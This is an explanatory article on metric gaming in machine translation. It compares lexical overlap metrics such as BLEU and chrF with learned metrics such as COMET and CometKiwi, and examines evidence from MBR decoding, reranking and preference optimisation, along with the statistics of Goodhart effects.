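# Metric gaming and the divergence of learned and lexical quality metrics in text generation

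## How text quality is scored and how models are optimised for a score

Metric gaming in text generation occurs when an automatic quality score rises more than quality does, whether or not anyone intends it. It has been studied mainly in machine translation, where researchers have scored output by computer for more than two decades. At first they counted the words the output shared with a human translation. Since about 2020, they have increasingly used neural networks that predict how a person would rate the output. Developers soon began using these networks to build translation systems as well as compare them. Optimising a system for a predicted rating raises that rating, but the output's overlap with the human translation sometimes falls at the same time. Researchers disagree about whether that fall is a warning sign.

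Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers give every participating team the same source texts, collect the translations and have people rate them. Other WMT competitions test automatic metrics against those ratings, which developers then use to train new metrics.

### Counting shared words and characters

A lexical metric scores an output by the words or characters it shares with a reference, a human-written translation of the same source. BLEU, which researchers at IBM published in 2002, compares word n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, it calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Only exact word matches count, so if the reference is "big house",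 the output "big houses" gets credit for "big" but not for "houses".

Maja Popović's chrF (2015) softens this by counting runs of characters. It has two ingredients. Precision, P, is the share of the output's character n-grams that also occur in the reference, averaged over all lengths from 1 to N. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's character n-grams that also occur in the output, averaged in the same way. The score combines them:

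chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The weight β sets how much more recall counts than precision. The usual settings are N = 6 and β = 2, which Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* lists as the defaults of the standard scoring software. With β = 2, omissions lower the score more than additions do.

An example using only character bigrams, with spaces removed, shows this behaviour. The reference "big house" contains seven bigrams: bi, ig, gh, ho, ou, us, se. The output "big houses" contains the same seven plus es, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7, and the score is 5 × 0.875 × 1 / (4 × 0.875 + 1), or about 0.97. The output "large home" has eight bigrams, of which only ho occurs in the reference, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1/7, and the score is about 0.14. With all six n-gram lengths, the scores change little, to 0.96 and 0.10.

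Both outputs are close to the reference in meaning. If anything, "large home" is the better translation, because the phrase refers to one house and "big houses" is plural, yet "large home" scores a seventh as much. The effect is smaller on a test set of a few thousand sentences, because good translations of the same text share names, numbers and many common words. Still, a change in a system's usual word choices can change its chrF score without changing the meaning.

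### What human annotators do

Direct assessment (DA) is the oldest rating method still in the training data. A rater scores a whole translation from 0 to 100. The method is quick and raters need no special training, but the scores are noisy.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter procedure based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Professional translators read each segment in the context of its document and highlight every error, up to a maximum of five per segment. They give each error a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale conventions) and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25. Scores therefore range from 0, which is perfect, to 25. A sentence with one mistranslated verb (major) and two clumsy phrases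 (minor) would score 7.

The choice of rating procedure changed the results. WMT's own 2020 ratings for English to German ranked one of three human translations last of ten. Under MQM, the three human translations ranked above all the machine translations, and the best human translation had 0.75 penalty points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine translation. Freitag and colleagues also found that automatic metrics built on pretrained neural networks could agree with the MQM ratings more closely than crowd workers did. A weak human evaluation can therefore be a worse guide than a good metric, so claims based on human judgments need to specify who the judges were.

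MQM is expensive, so *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper protocol, ESA. Annotators mark each faulty span as minor or major, without categorising the error, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their markings still visible. In one published example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data, and the annotator gave it 70. ESA uses the annotator's score instead of a sum of penalties because a sum can count one mistake twice when it affects several words, and because a sum grows with the length of the text.

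Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on twelve systems and one human translation from WMT 2023. ESA ranked 94.9% of the pairs of these translation sources in the same order as WMT's original MQM ratings, the same rate as a new round of MQM by other professionals. But the new MQM annotators marked only 0.53 errors per segment, while the original annotators had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Rankings are far more consistent between groups of annotators than absolute scores are, so a system's MQM score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores the same annotators gave other systems.

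*Contrastive ESA* (2026), the newest form of human evaluation, has annotators compare several translations of a document on one screen. They mark the errors in each and score each translation in steps of 5%, with a written description for each band of scores. WMT (2026) now ranks automatic metrics by their correlation with these contrastive scores.

### How a learned metric works

A learned metric is a neural model trained on such ratings to predict the quality of a text. It is usually built from a multilingual encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and has already been trained on large amounts of text in many languages. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings even when they share few words, so a learned metric can give credit for "large home".

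Much later work follows the design of *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020). The encoder processes the source, the output and the reference separately, and a pooling step averages the word embeddings into one embedding for each text. The model then compares the output's embedding with those of the source and the reference by taking element-wise products and absolute differences. A small network turns these features, together with the output and reference embeddings, into a single score. Training on rated translations adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between its score and the human one. The COMET team left the raw source embedding out of the final features because it added almost nothing, and most of the useful information came from the reference.

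BLEURT takes only the output and the reference, and its encoder processes them together. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) had only a few thousand ratings for some of their tasks, too few to train on safely. They therefore first made about 6.5 million damaged or paraphrased versions of Wikipedia sentences, and trained the model to predict several easily computed signals, including BLEU, for each pair of original and altered sentences before fitting it to human ratings. They were worried about drift, because a metric fitted to the systems of 2015 may fail to tell apart the best systems of 2019, whose outputs look different from anything in its training data.

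A quality estimator (QE) scores an output without a reference. CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) entered at WMT, joins the source and the output and passes them through the encoder, and a small network turns the result into a score. Its early training, on 657,000 rated translations, used references, but the finished model works without them. This is a large practical advantage because a developer can score any output for any source text, including text that nobody has translated, thousands of times an hour while a model is training or running.

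Some later metrics belong to both types. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) presents one model that accepts the source, the reference or both. The model also labels each piece of the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error, converts those labels into an MQM-style score, and gives that score a weight of 2/9 in its final score. Google's MetricX also works with or without a reference. It predicts an MQM-style penalty, so lower scores are better, and many papers report an improvement as a decrease. The 2025 version, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, uses the open-weight language model Gemma 3 as its encoder.

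Both teams had to add artificial failures to the training data. The xCOMET team replaced real translations with random sentences, or repeated a phrase up to ten times. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) added fluent sentences unrelated to the source and translations that omit part of it. Real rated data contain few such failures, and a learned metric's score for a fault is an extrapolation when its training data contain few examples of that fault.

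Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, tested how well metrics predict annotators' MQM ratings of WMT 2021 news translations. On single segments, averaged over three language pairs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, times 100) was 11.9 for BLEU, 15.7 for chrF and 28.3 for COMET. COMET was clearly better, but still far from reliable on any one sentence. It lost this advantage when the metrics were used to decide which of two systems was better. chrF agreed with the annotators on 74.1% of system pairs and COMET on 69.3%, though there were so few pairs that the difference could be due to chance.

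Metrics are less accurate without a reference, and how much less depends on the text. Agrawal, Farajian and colleagues (2024), in *Is Context Helpful for Chat Translation Evaluation?*, tested lexical and learned metrics on customer-support chats translated from English. Correlation with MQM was 0.633 for COMET, 0.531 for chrF and 0.300 for CometKiwi, which uses no reference. On only the translations containing at least one error, CometKiwi roughly matched chrF (0.416 against 0.404). The gap has since become small on WMT's more ordinary test data. The reference-free (QE) version of MetricX-25 ordered 54.97% of English–German segment pairs correctly, against 55.66% for the version with references.

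The references have also changed. In its 2026 metrics task, WMT supplied references for only some languages, and these were machine translations, either corrected by people or selected automatically. Vamvas and colleagues had already tested metrics under roughly these conditions, using error-free machine output in place of human references. The segment-level correlation of chrF fell by a fifth and that of COMET by 3%. When an output's chrF score falls against such references, it may only have moved away from another machine's wording.

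General-purpose large language models (LLMs) can now score text quality from a prompt, without training on ratings. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had open models of under 30 billion parameters produce a score, a list of MQM errors and a corrected translation in one pass. The scores ranked systems better than traditional neural metrics did. Lavie (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large LLMs ranked systems well, but older metrics that use a reference remained better on single segments.

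### Where a score enters a system

Without any metric, a translation model produces text by greedy decoding, taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, or by beam search, which keeps several partial translations in play and returns the most probable complete one. Developers can bring in a metric, which then becomes the target metric, at six points:

- In data filtering, they score the sentence pairs of a training corpus and throw out the low-scoring ones.
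- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on selected outputs, they sample several translations of each source, keep the ones with the highest scores and train the model further to make those more probable.
- In preference optimisation, they pair a high-scoring output with a low-scoring one and train the model to raise the probability of the first relative to the second.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates translations during training, the metric's score serves as the reward, and an algorithm such as GRPO adjusts the model towards the outputs that earn more.
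- In reranking, they leave the trained model alone, sample several outputs for each source and keep the one that a quality estimator scores highest.
- In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, they also sample several outputs, but keep the one that agrees best with the rest according to a reference-based metric.

Developers often combine these methods, for instance by using reranked outputs as the examples for SFT. Direct Quality Optimization, published in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, is a form of preference optimisation that uses a quality estimator instead of human preferences. In the reported experiments, it improved translations according to both human evaluation and automatic metrics.

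Current systems commonly select among samples, though the selector need not be a learned metric. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM produce a pool of candidates for each segment by repeatedly refining its own output. Other LLM calls then compared the candidates two at a time, and the team submitted the one with the most wins, in all 23 translation directions. On the previous year's data, these pairwise comparisons clearly worked better than scoring each candidate separately.

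WMT's organisers based the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) on automatic scores. They warned that it might favour systems using QE reranking or MBR decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace it. The underlying problem is called metric interference, which means using the same or a related metric both to optimise a system and to evaluate it.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

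MBR decoding needs a fuller explanation, because it uses a reference-based metric at a moment when no reference exists. The sampled outputs stand in for it. With H as the set of N sampled candidates and u(h, r) as the metric's score for candidate h when r is the reference, the rule is:

chosen output = the h in H with the highest value of (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ u(h, r), summing over every other candidate r in H

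The samples reflect the model's probabilities, so if those probabilities are sound, a candidate that scores well against most of the samples has a high expected score against the unknown correct translation. The method takes a lot of computing time. Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *MBRS*, a software library for the method, used 1,024 candidates per sentence, and scoring each one against all of them takes about a million metric calls.

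Suppose a model samples three translations of a phrase about a single house: "big house", "big houses" and "large home". The table gives each sample's average score against the other two, first with the bigram version of chrF from above and then with a learned metric. The learned metric's pairwise scores are invented and are the same whichever sample is the reference. They are 0.9 for "big house" and "large home", 0.8 for "big house" and "big houses", and 0.7 for "big houses" and "large home".

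| Candidate | Average with bigram chrF | Average with the invented learned metric |
|---|---|---|
| big house | (0.90 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.51 | (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 |
| big houses | (0.97 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.55 | (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75 |
| large home | (0.14 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.13 | (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80 |

With chrF, the rule picks "big houses", the only candidate with a mistake, because chrF emphasises recall and so penalises the extra letter only lightly. With the learned metric, it picks "big house", and "large home" rises from last by a wide margin to a close second. The model and its three samples are the same in both columns. MBR decoding therefore favours whatever the chosen metric rewards, including faults.

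### The puzzle

Deguchi and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison at full scale, translating the WMT 2022 test set from English to German with M2M100, a small, older translation model. Higher is better for every score in this table.

| How the output was chosen | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.1 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 56.5 | 76.0 |
| Most probable of 1,024 samples | 23.8 | 50.1 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 74.2 |
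| Reranking of those samples with CometKiwi | 22.5 | 51.8 | 82.1 | 58.4 | 83.6 |
| MBR decoding with chrF | 24.4 | 54.2 | 76.3 | 56.4 | 75.1 |

Compared with beam search, reranking raised the CometKiwi score by 7.6 points but lowered chrF by 1.0 and BLEU by 2.6. The pattern was the same from German to English, where CometKiwi rose by 5.7 while chrF fell by 1.8 and BLEU by 3.5. Optimising for chrF had the opposite but smaller effect, raising chrF by 1.4 and lowering all three learned scores.

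Part of the apparent loss of overlap in a published comparison can also come from the choice of baseline, because beam search is a strong baseline for lexical metrics. Compared with the most probable of the samples being reranked, reranking translations into German raised chrF by 1.7 points and lowered only BLEU.

COMET and BLEURT rose along with CometKiwi, although neither was the target. However, COMET shares much of CometKiwi's design and training data. All five columns are automatic scores, so the table does not show whether a German reader would prefer the reranked translations.

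Such a divergence has three possible interpretations. It may be harmless, if the optimised system translates as well or better but scores lower on the lexical metric because its wording differs from the reference. It may be a sign of gaming, if part of the gain in the learned score corresponds to nothing a reader would value. Or it may have no fixed meaning, because whether overlap falls, and whether quality falls with it, depends on the training objective and data that a developer combines with the metric.

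## The case that a lower overlap score does no harm

On the harmless interpretation, the lexical metric is at fault. A sentence has many good translations, but a test set usually contains only one of them, so a developer who sees a learned score rise and BLEU fall may have nothing to fix.

Human translations can also score low on overlap, which supports this view. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) scored one human translation of the WMT 2021 English-to-German news test set using another as the reference. The human translation got 31.5 BLEU and 60.9 chrF, while beam search output from their own translation model got 34.3 and 62.5. Professional translators who marked errors under MQM rated the human translation much better, giving it 0.39 penalty points per segment and the beam search output 2.03.

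In one German-to-English example, a news sentence says that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something everyone could see coming. Beam search translated this word for word as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which makes no sense in English. One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably", and another that it happened "on cue". If either human translation is the reference, the other one and the mistranslation both match it in only two words, "the outbreak".

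### Which metrics agree with people

When two kinds of metric disagree, it is reasonable to trust the one with the better record. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics with expert MQM ratings of news, social media, e-commerce and conversation in three translation directions. BLEURT ranked 84.7% of system pairs in the same order as the annotators, COMET-22 83.9%, and CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, 78.8%. The figures for the lexical metrics were 73.4% for chrF and 70.8% for BLEU. On single segments from English to German, the rank correlation with the annotators was 0.36 for COMET-22, 0.21 for chrF and 0.16 for BLEU. In the smaller comparison by Vamvas and colleagues, however, COMET had no such lead in ranking systems.

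The result depends on who judges. For six directions into English, WMT had crowd workers compare each output with the reference instead of the source. Measured against their ratings, chrF did better than COMET-22, by 66.6% to 62.6%. Freitag and colleagues suspected that these workers were quickly comparing surface wording, which is also what a lexical metric does, and advised against using such ratings. In 13 other directions, bilingual raters worked from the source, and their ratings again favoured COMET-22, by 84.2% to 76.2%. Metrics have changed a good deal since 2022, but the paper's subtitle based its advice to stop using BLEU on this evidence.

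These percentages describe how metrics perform on a broad pool of systems, few of which had used the metric to choose their output. A metric can rank such a pool well and still be unreliable for a system optimised for it. Showing that a lower overlap score does no harm therefore requires direct evidence that people prefer the optimised text.

### MBR decoding with BLEURT

Freitag and colleagues trained a translation model with 375 million parameters, drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence and applied MBR decoding with several metrics in turn. They used two versions of BLEURT. The newer one, v0.2, was trained on more human ratings, plus artificial examples meant to help it recognise very bad translations. The table gives the English-to-German results, with v0.2 in the BLEURT column. Lower MQM scores are better.

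| Output | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 57.7 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 60.9 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

With BLEURT v0.2, BLEU fell by 8.9 points, a large drop, but the penalty from expert raters also fell, by 18%. Both BLEURT versions beat beam search by a statistically significant margin. MBR decoding with chrF raised chrF but gave a slightly worse MQM score than beam search.

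The improvement came from reducing errors that matter to readers. Major errors from wording unsuited to the context dropped from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, awkward phrasing from 66 to 46, and omissions from 18 to 7. From German to English, the pattern was the same but weaker. BLEU fell from 33.1 to 28.4, and the MQM score improved from 0.345 to 0.272, though that improvement was not statistically significant. Beam search had left much less to correct in that direction.

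Freitag and colleagues also used BLEU to measure how similar the German translations were to each other. Translations from three of the strongest WMT systems of 2021 were far more alike than the two human translations, scoring between 56 and 68 against one another, compared with 31 for the human pair. The BLEURT-selected output fell outside this group of similar machine translations, scoring 40 against beam search from the same model and about 25 against either human translation.

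### References that contain errors

A correct translation loses overlap points where the reference is wrong. In the German to English MBR experiments, annotators gave the human reference a worse MQM score (0.447) than any of the machine outputs, and a check confirmed that the reference contained critical errors. One of the two English–German references at WMT22 also contained errors, and annotators ranked it behind an online translation system.

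Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this observation. They compared the human reference translations in FLORES-200, a set of 2,009 sentences translated into many languages, with output from GPT-4 and from ALMA, their own 13-billion-parameter translation model. They scored all three with two large learned metrics that need no reference, xCOMET and KIWI-XXL (a bigger version of CometKiwi). For translation into English, the average KIWI-XXL score over five languages was 85.3 for the references, 88.3 for ALMA and 89.2 for GPT-4. ALMA's translation scored higher than the reference for 73% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 60% on xCOMET. For translation out of English, the references scored slightly higher on average, but the machine translation still scored higher on each metric for a third to a half of the sentences.

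One example is a Chinese sentence about the Haitian politician Martelly. The English reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while GPT-4 spelled out "Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP)", as the Chinese does. FLORES-200 consists of English sentences that translators put into other languages, so the short English sentence is the original and the Chinese translator added the explanation. This makes the example weaker evidence against the reference than it first appears, but the reference is still a poor standard for judging a system that sees only the Chinese.

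Xu and colleagues concluded that a model trained to imitate references cannot be expected to surpass them. For each source sentence, they scored the reference, the GPT-4 translation and the ALMA translation with both metrics. The candidate with the highest average became the chosen output and the one with the lowest the rejected output, even if it was the human reference. Then they trained ALMA to minimise the CPO loss, where p is the probability that the model gives an output:

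loss = −log σ(β · log p(chosen) − β · log p(rejected)) − log p(chosen)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the gap between the two outputs counts. The first part of the loss shrinks as the chosen output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The second part is the ordinary SFT term, which keeps the model close to the chosen outputs. An older method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), has no SFT term and measures both probabilities relative to those of a frozen copy of the starting model. CPO doesn't use this copy, which saves memory and time.

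The training used about 22,000 sentence pairs and adjusted a number of parameters equal to only 0.1% of the model's total. The resulting model, ALMA-R, matched or beat GPT-4 and the WMT winners on many of the reference-free scores. The table gives averages over five languages on the WMT 2021 and 2022 test sets.

| Translations | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-XXL | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English: reference | – | – | 83.47 | 92.85 |
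| Out of English: ALMA | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Out of English: ALMA-R | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 | 94.05 |
| Into English: reference | – | – | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| Into English: ALMA | 35.82 | 84.59 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Into English: ALMA-R | 35.45 | 85.21 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

In translation from English, BLEU fell in all five languages, by 4.8 points on average. Xu and colleagues discounted the drop, arguing that BLEU suits weak models and becomes less useful once models can phrase things in many ways. They pointed to the WMT winner for Czech to English, which scored 64.1 BLEU against GPT-4's 46.9, although GPT-4 had the higher xCOMET score. They suspected that the winner had trained on text close to the test set, so that it matched the references without translating better.

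Flawed references do not explain the fall in BLEU well, however. On the two metrics, the references scored lower than ALMA's output for translation into English and slightly higher for translation out of English. If bad references were lowering BLEU, the larger drop should have been in translation into English, but BLEU hardly changed there. The different-wording argument avoids this objection, since BLEU penalises a sound paraphrase even when the reference is sound. The case against the references is also circular, because the metrics used to judge them inferior were also used to choose the training examples and grade the result.

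Xu and colleagues ran several checks for metric gaming. When they chose the training examples with xCOMET alone, KIWI-XXL rose almost as much as before. BLEURT, which has a different design, rose by about one point for translation out of English. They also argued that gaming a metric must be hard, because neither SFT nor DPO on the same data raised KIWI-XXL or xCOMET in that direction. This last argument is weak, because the failure of two methods to raise the scores is little evidence that a third raised them without gaming.

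Their human evaluation is better evidence. Four bilingual speakers rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced each one. ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R 5.16. ALMA-R's translation was better for 37.5% of the sentences, worse for 22.2% and tied for the rest. BLEU for Chinese to English had fallen from 25.5 to 23.2, so here a modest fall accompanied better translations. The human evaluation did not cover translation from English, where BLEU fell more, by 3.8 to 6.1 points depending on the language.

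### Direct Quality Optimization

Professional translators judged the results of Direct Quality Optimization (DQO) in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wübker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a 500-million-parameter model that translates English into 30 languages. In each of five rounds, they sampled 64 translations of each of 8,000 English sentences and added the greedy translation. The translation with the highest CometKiwi score became the chosen output, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected output. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then sampled again from the updated model so that the examples stayed relevant to it. The DQO training used only five of the 30 languages.

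The case for DQO extends the complaint about reference translations to the training data. An earlier audit found that 15% of the sentence pairs in ParaCrawl, a large collection mined from the web, did not match in meaning, nor did 32% of those in another collection, CCMatrix. Even careful human translations keep traces of the source language's grammar and word order, which readers like less than text originally written in their language. A model that improves should therefore move away from its training data. In a separate English–German experiment, DQO raised the COMET scores but made the model worse at predicting the translations it had learned from.

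For the human evaluation, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, chose Japanese and Lithuanian, which were not used in the DQO training. Professional translators annotated translations of 100 segments in each language from before and after the training. The MQM penalty fell from 6.26 to 5.22 in Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 in Lithuanian, both statistically significant differences. The sample is small, but the results are good evidence that optimising for a quality estimator can produce better translations.

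Average overlap rose, so this result is not evidence about falling overlap. Across the 30 languages, average BLEU went from 34.2 to 35.3 on one test set and from 30.3 to 31.2 on another. In the preprint's figures for the data used in the human evaluation, BLEU rose by 2.5 points in Japanese and 1.9 in Lithuanian. Hindi was the only language in which BLEU fell while the learned scores rose, and nobody evaluated the Hindi translations by hand.

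The starting model's quality may explain the rise. Annotators found about one major error per segment in its output, and correcting a clear error tends to bring a text closer to any correct reference. In Latvian, for example, writers respell foreign names to fit the language. The starting model did this inconsistently, while the trained model almost always did, turning "Carolyn Wilson" into "Karolīna Vilsona". If the reference follows this convention, that change would raise both learned and lexical scores.

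### Falls that came with worse translations

The MBR experiments that support the harmless view also contain the clearest counterexamples to it. Freitag and colleagues repeated the BLEURT v0.2 run with a smaller model of 93 million parameters. They also reranked the larger model's samples with two early quality estimators, COMET-QE-20 and COMET-QE-21. Three professional translators rated the German output from 0 to 6. Each cell below gives the beam search score, then the optimised output's score.

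| Method | BLEU | Target metric | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with BLEURT, larger model | 34.3 → 25.4 | 71.6 → 79.0 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| MBR with BLEURT, smaller model | 32.2 → 21.8 | 69.7 → 70.5 | 4.31 → 3.55 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE-20, larger model | 34.3 → 20.1 | 36.0 → 60.6 | 4.47 → 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE-21, larger model | 34.3 → 15.2 | 10.9 → 12.8 | 4.47 → 3.44 |

In all four rows the target metric rose and BLEU fell, but people preferred the result in only one. That row also had the smallest drop in BLEU, so the size of the drop may help predict whether people will prefer the result, though four cases are too few to establish this.

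The failures have understandable causes. The smaller model produced worse samples, which gave MBR decoding poorer candidates and poorer stand-ins for the reference. The larger model also produced some bad samples, and the reranked output contained translations with crucial errors or no relation to the source. MBR decoding compares samples with one another, so it usually rejects outliers, whereas reranking depends entirely on the estimator to score bad samples low. The experiments used raw samples and estimators from 2020 and 2021. Deguchi and colleagues, who reranked with the later CometKiwi, saw a much smaller fall in overlap. Still, the older results show that a rise in a learned metric is not enough reason to dismiss a fall in overlap.

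Selecting with a learned metric did not always beat selecting with BLEU. For the WMT22 metrics task, Freitag and colleagues added MBR output selected with BLEU, COMET and BLEURT. From Chinese to English, BLEURT had the best MQM score (lower is better), with 2.51 to BLEU's 3.00. From English to German, BLEU was best with 0.96, followed by COMET with 1.08 and BLEURT with 1.11. BLEU also beat COMET from English to Russian, with 1.85 to 2.10.

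Even where the optimised text was better, the target metric exaggerated the improvement. In the main English–German experiment, BLEURT v0.2 scored the MBR output 7.4 points above beam search, higher than the human translation, which scored 4.0 points above it. The MQM annotators gave the MBR output 0.37 fewer penalty points per segment than beam search and the human translation 1.64 fewer, so MBR decoding had closed less than a quarter of the gap between beam search and the human translation. Using BLEURT v0.2 for MBR decoding instead of the older BLEURT lowered BLEU by a further 3.8 points and raised the BLEURT v0.2 score by 1.9, but did not improve the MQM score.

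## The case that part of the learned score's rise is gaming

BLEURT scored the MBR output above a human translation, although professional annotators rated the human translation far higher. Some exaggeration of this kind is likely whenever a system selects outputs by an imperfect score, even if the metric has no particular fault and nobody is trying to exploit one.

### Selecting on a noisy score

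Suppose a metric's score M for a candidate translation is the candidate's true quality Q plus an error E:

M = Q + E

Let Q and E be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. M then has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best of 20 candidates raises the metric score by 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of M, so they also contribute equally to an unusually high M. The chosen candidate is therefore only 1.32 better than an average one, and the other 1.32 is error that happened to be favourable. In general:

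gain in quality = gain in metric score × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The selection did improve the translation, but by half as much as the metric indicates, so this counts as metric gaming.

A developer might check the result with a second metric, M₂ = Q + E₂, whose error also has a variance of 1. If E₂ is unrelated to E, M₂ gains 1.32 on average, which is the true improvement. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the favourable error carries over and M₂ gains 1.32 + 0.66 = 1.98, which overstates the improvement by half. Learned metrics often share training data and encoders, so some correlation is likely, but its size has to be measured.

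*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which is about language models optimised against a learned reward, calls this effect "regressional Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The figure of one-half depends on quality and metric error having equal variances. The relevant quality variance is the variance among candidates for a single source sentence. If a strong model produces 20 translations of nearly equal quality, with a variance of 0.25, and the metric's error variance is still 1, the metric score rises by 2.09 but quality by only 0.42, so four fifths of the metric's gain is error. Samples from one model also resemble each other, so 20 of them offer less choice than 20 independent draws, and both gains shrink.

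Training with squared error, as for COMET, pushes a metric towards predicting the average human rating of translations it cannot tell apart. If it learned these averages perfectly, its scores would already account for its uncertainty, so selecting by them would not exaggerate the gain. But this holds only for candidates like those in the training data. Metrics learn mostly from the finished output of WMT systems, while rerankers and MBR decoding often choose among raw samples, which contain different errors.

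The assumption of normal errors matters even more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that stricter selection keeps improving quality without limit if the error is independent of quality, very large errors are rare enough, and quality has no upper bound. With a normal error, too, the true gain always grows along with the metric's. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true reward did not always rise with the learned reward, so some assumption must have failed there.

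Rare, very large errors can produce such a reversal. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand, of average quality, gets 10 undeserved points from the metric. The chance that at least one such candidate is present is 2% among 20 candidates and 63% among 1,000. When one is present, it is almost always selected. Optimising harder, by choosing from 1,000 candidates instead of 20, therefore raises the average metric gain from 2.8 to more than 8 but lowers the average quality gain from about 1.3 to about 1.0.

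*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law, which makes huge ones fairly common, a measure can become negatively correlated with its goal at high scores. There is no general guarantee when error depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes one such case, in which the expected quality of the selected items falls to zero as selection becomes stricter. The theory therefore predicts some exaggeration under ordinary conditions, but the amount of exaggeration and whether quality suffers depend on the errors real metrics make.

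### Why overlap can fall as well

If the learned metric's errors were purely random, the chosen candidate would be somewhat better than average and otherwise typical, so its overlap with the reference, and therefore its chrF, should rise slightly. chrF can fall if the errors are systematic, meaning that the metric overrates some style of translation.

In the example with 20 candidates, suppose that the whole error comes from such a style. Selection then raises both quality and the amount of the overrated style by 1.32. If a lexical score rises by 0.3 for each unit of quality and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the style, it changes by 1.32 × (0.3 − 0.5), or −0.26. The translation improves, though by less than the learned score rises, while its lexical overlap falls. The harmless and gaming interpretations can therefore both be partly right about the same output.

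If the style that the learned metric overrates happens to be close to the reference, overlap rises along with the learned score, and the overrating can't be detected from chrF. A stable chrF score therefore doesn't prove that a gain is genuine.

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a metric can learn to reward something irrelevant. The researchers trained a version of COMET on rated translations, each tagged at the start with the year of its WMT competition. The average rating had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021, as systems improved. On new translations, changing only the tag from 2019 to 2021 raised the average score from 0.737 to 0.749. Real translations carry no such tags, but they have other features, such as subject matter or phrasing, that may have accompanied high ratings in the past.

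### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding can expose a metric's weaknesses because it searches a pool of candidates for one that the metric scores highly. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it this way in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained small translation models between English and German, drew 100 samples for each sentence of the WMT 2021 news test, and applied MBR decoding with several metrics. These included two versions of COMET, one trained on direct assessment (DA) ratings and the other on MQM ratings.

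Reading the output, they noticed that some facts had changed. A German sentence says that a musician called Green left his band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, kept the year, but decoding with COMET selected a fluent translation with the year 1980. In another case, decoding with COMET selected a sample that misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

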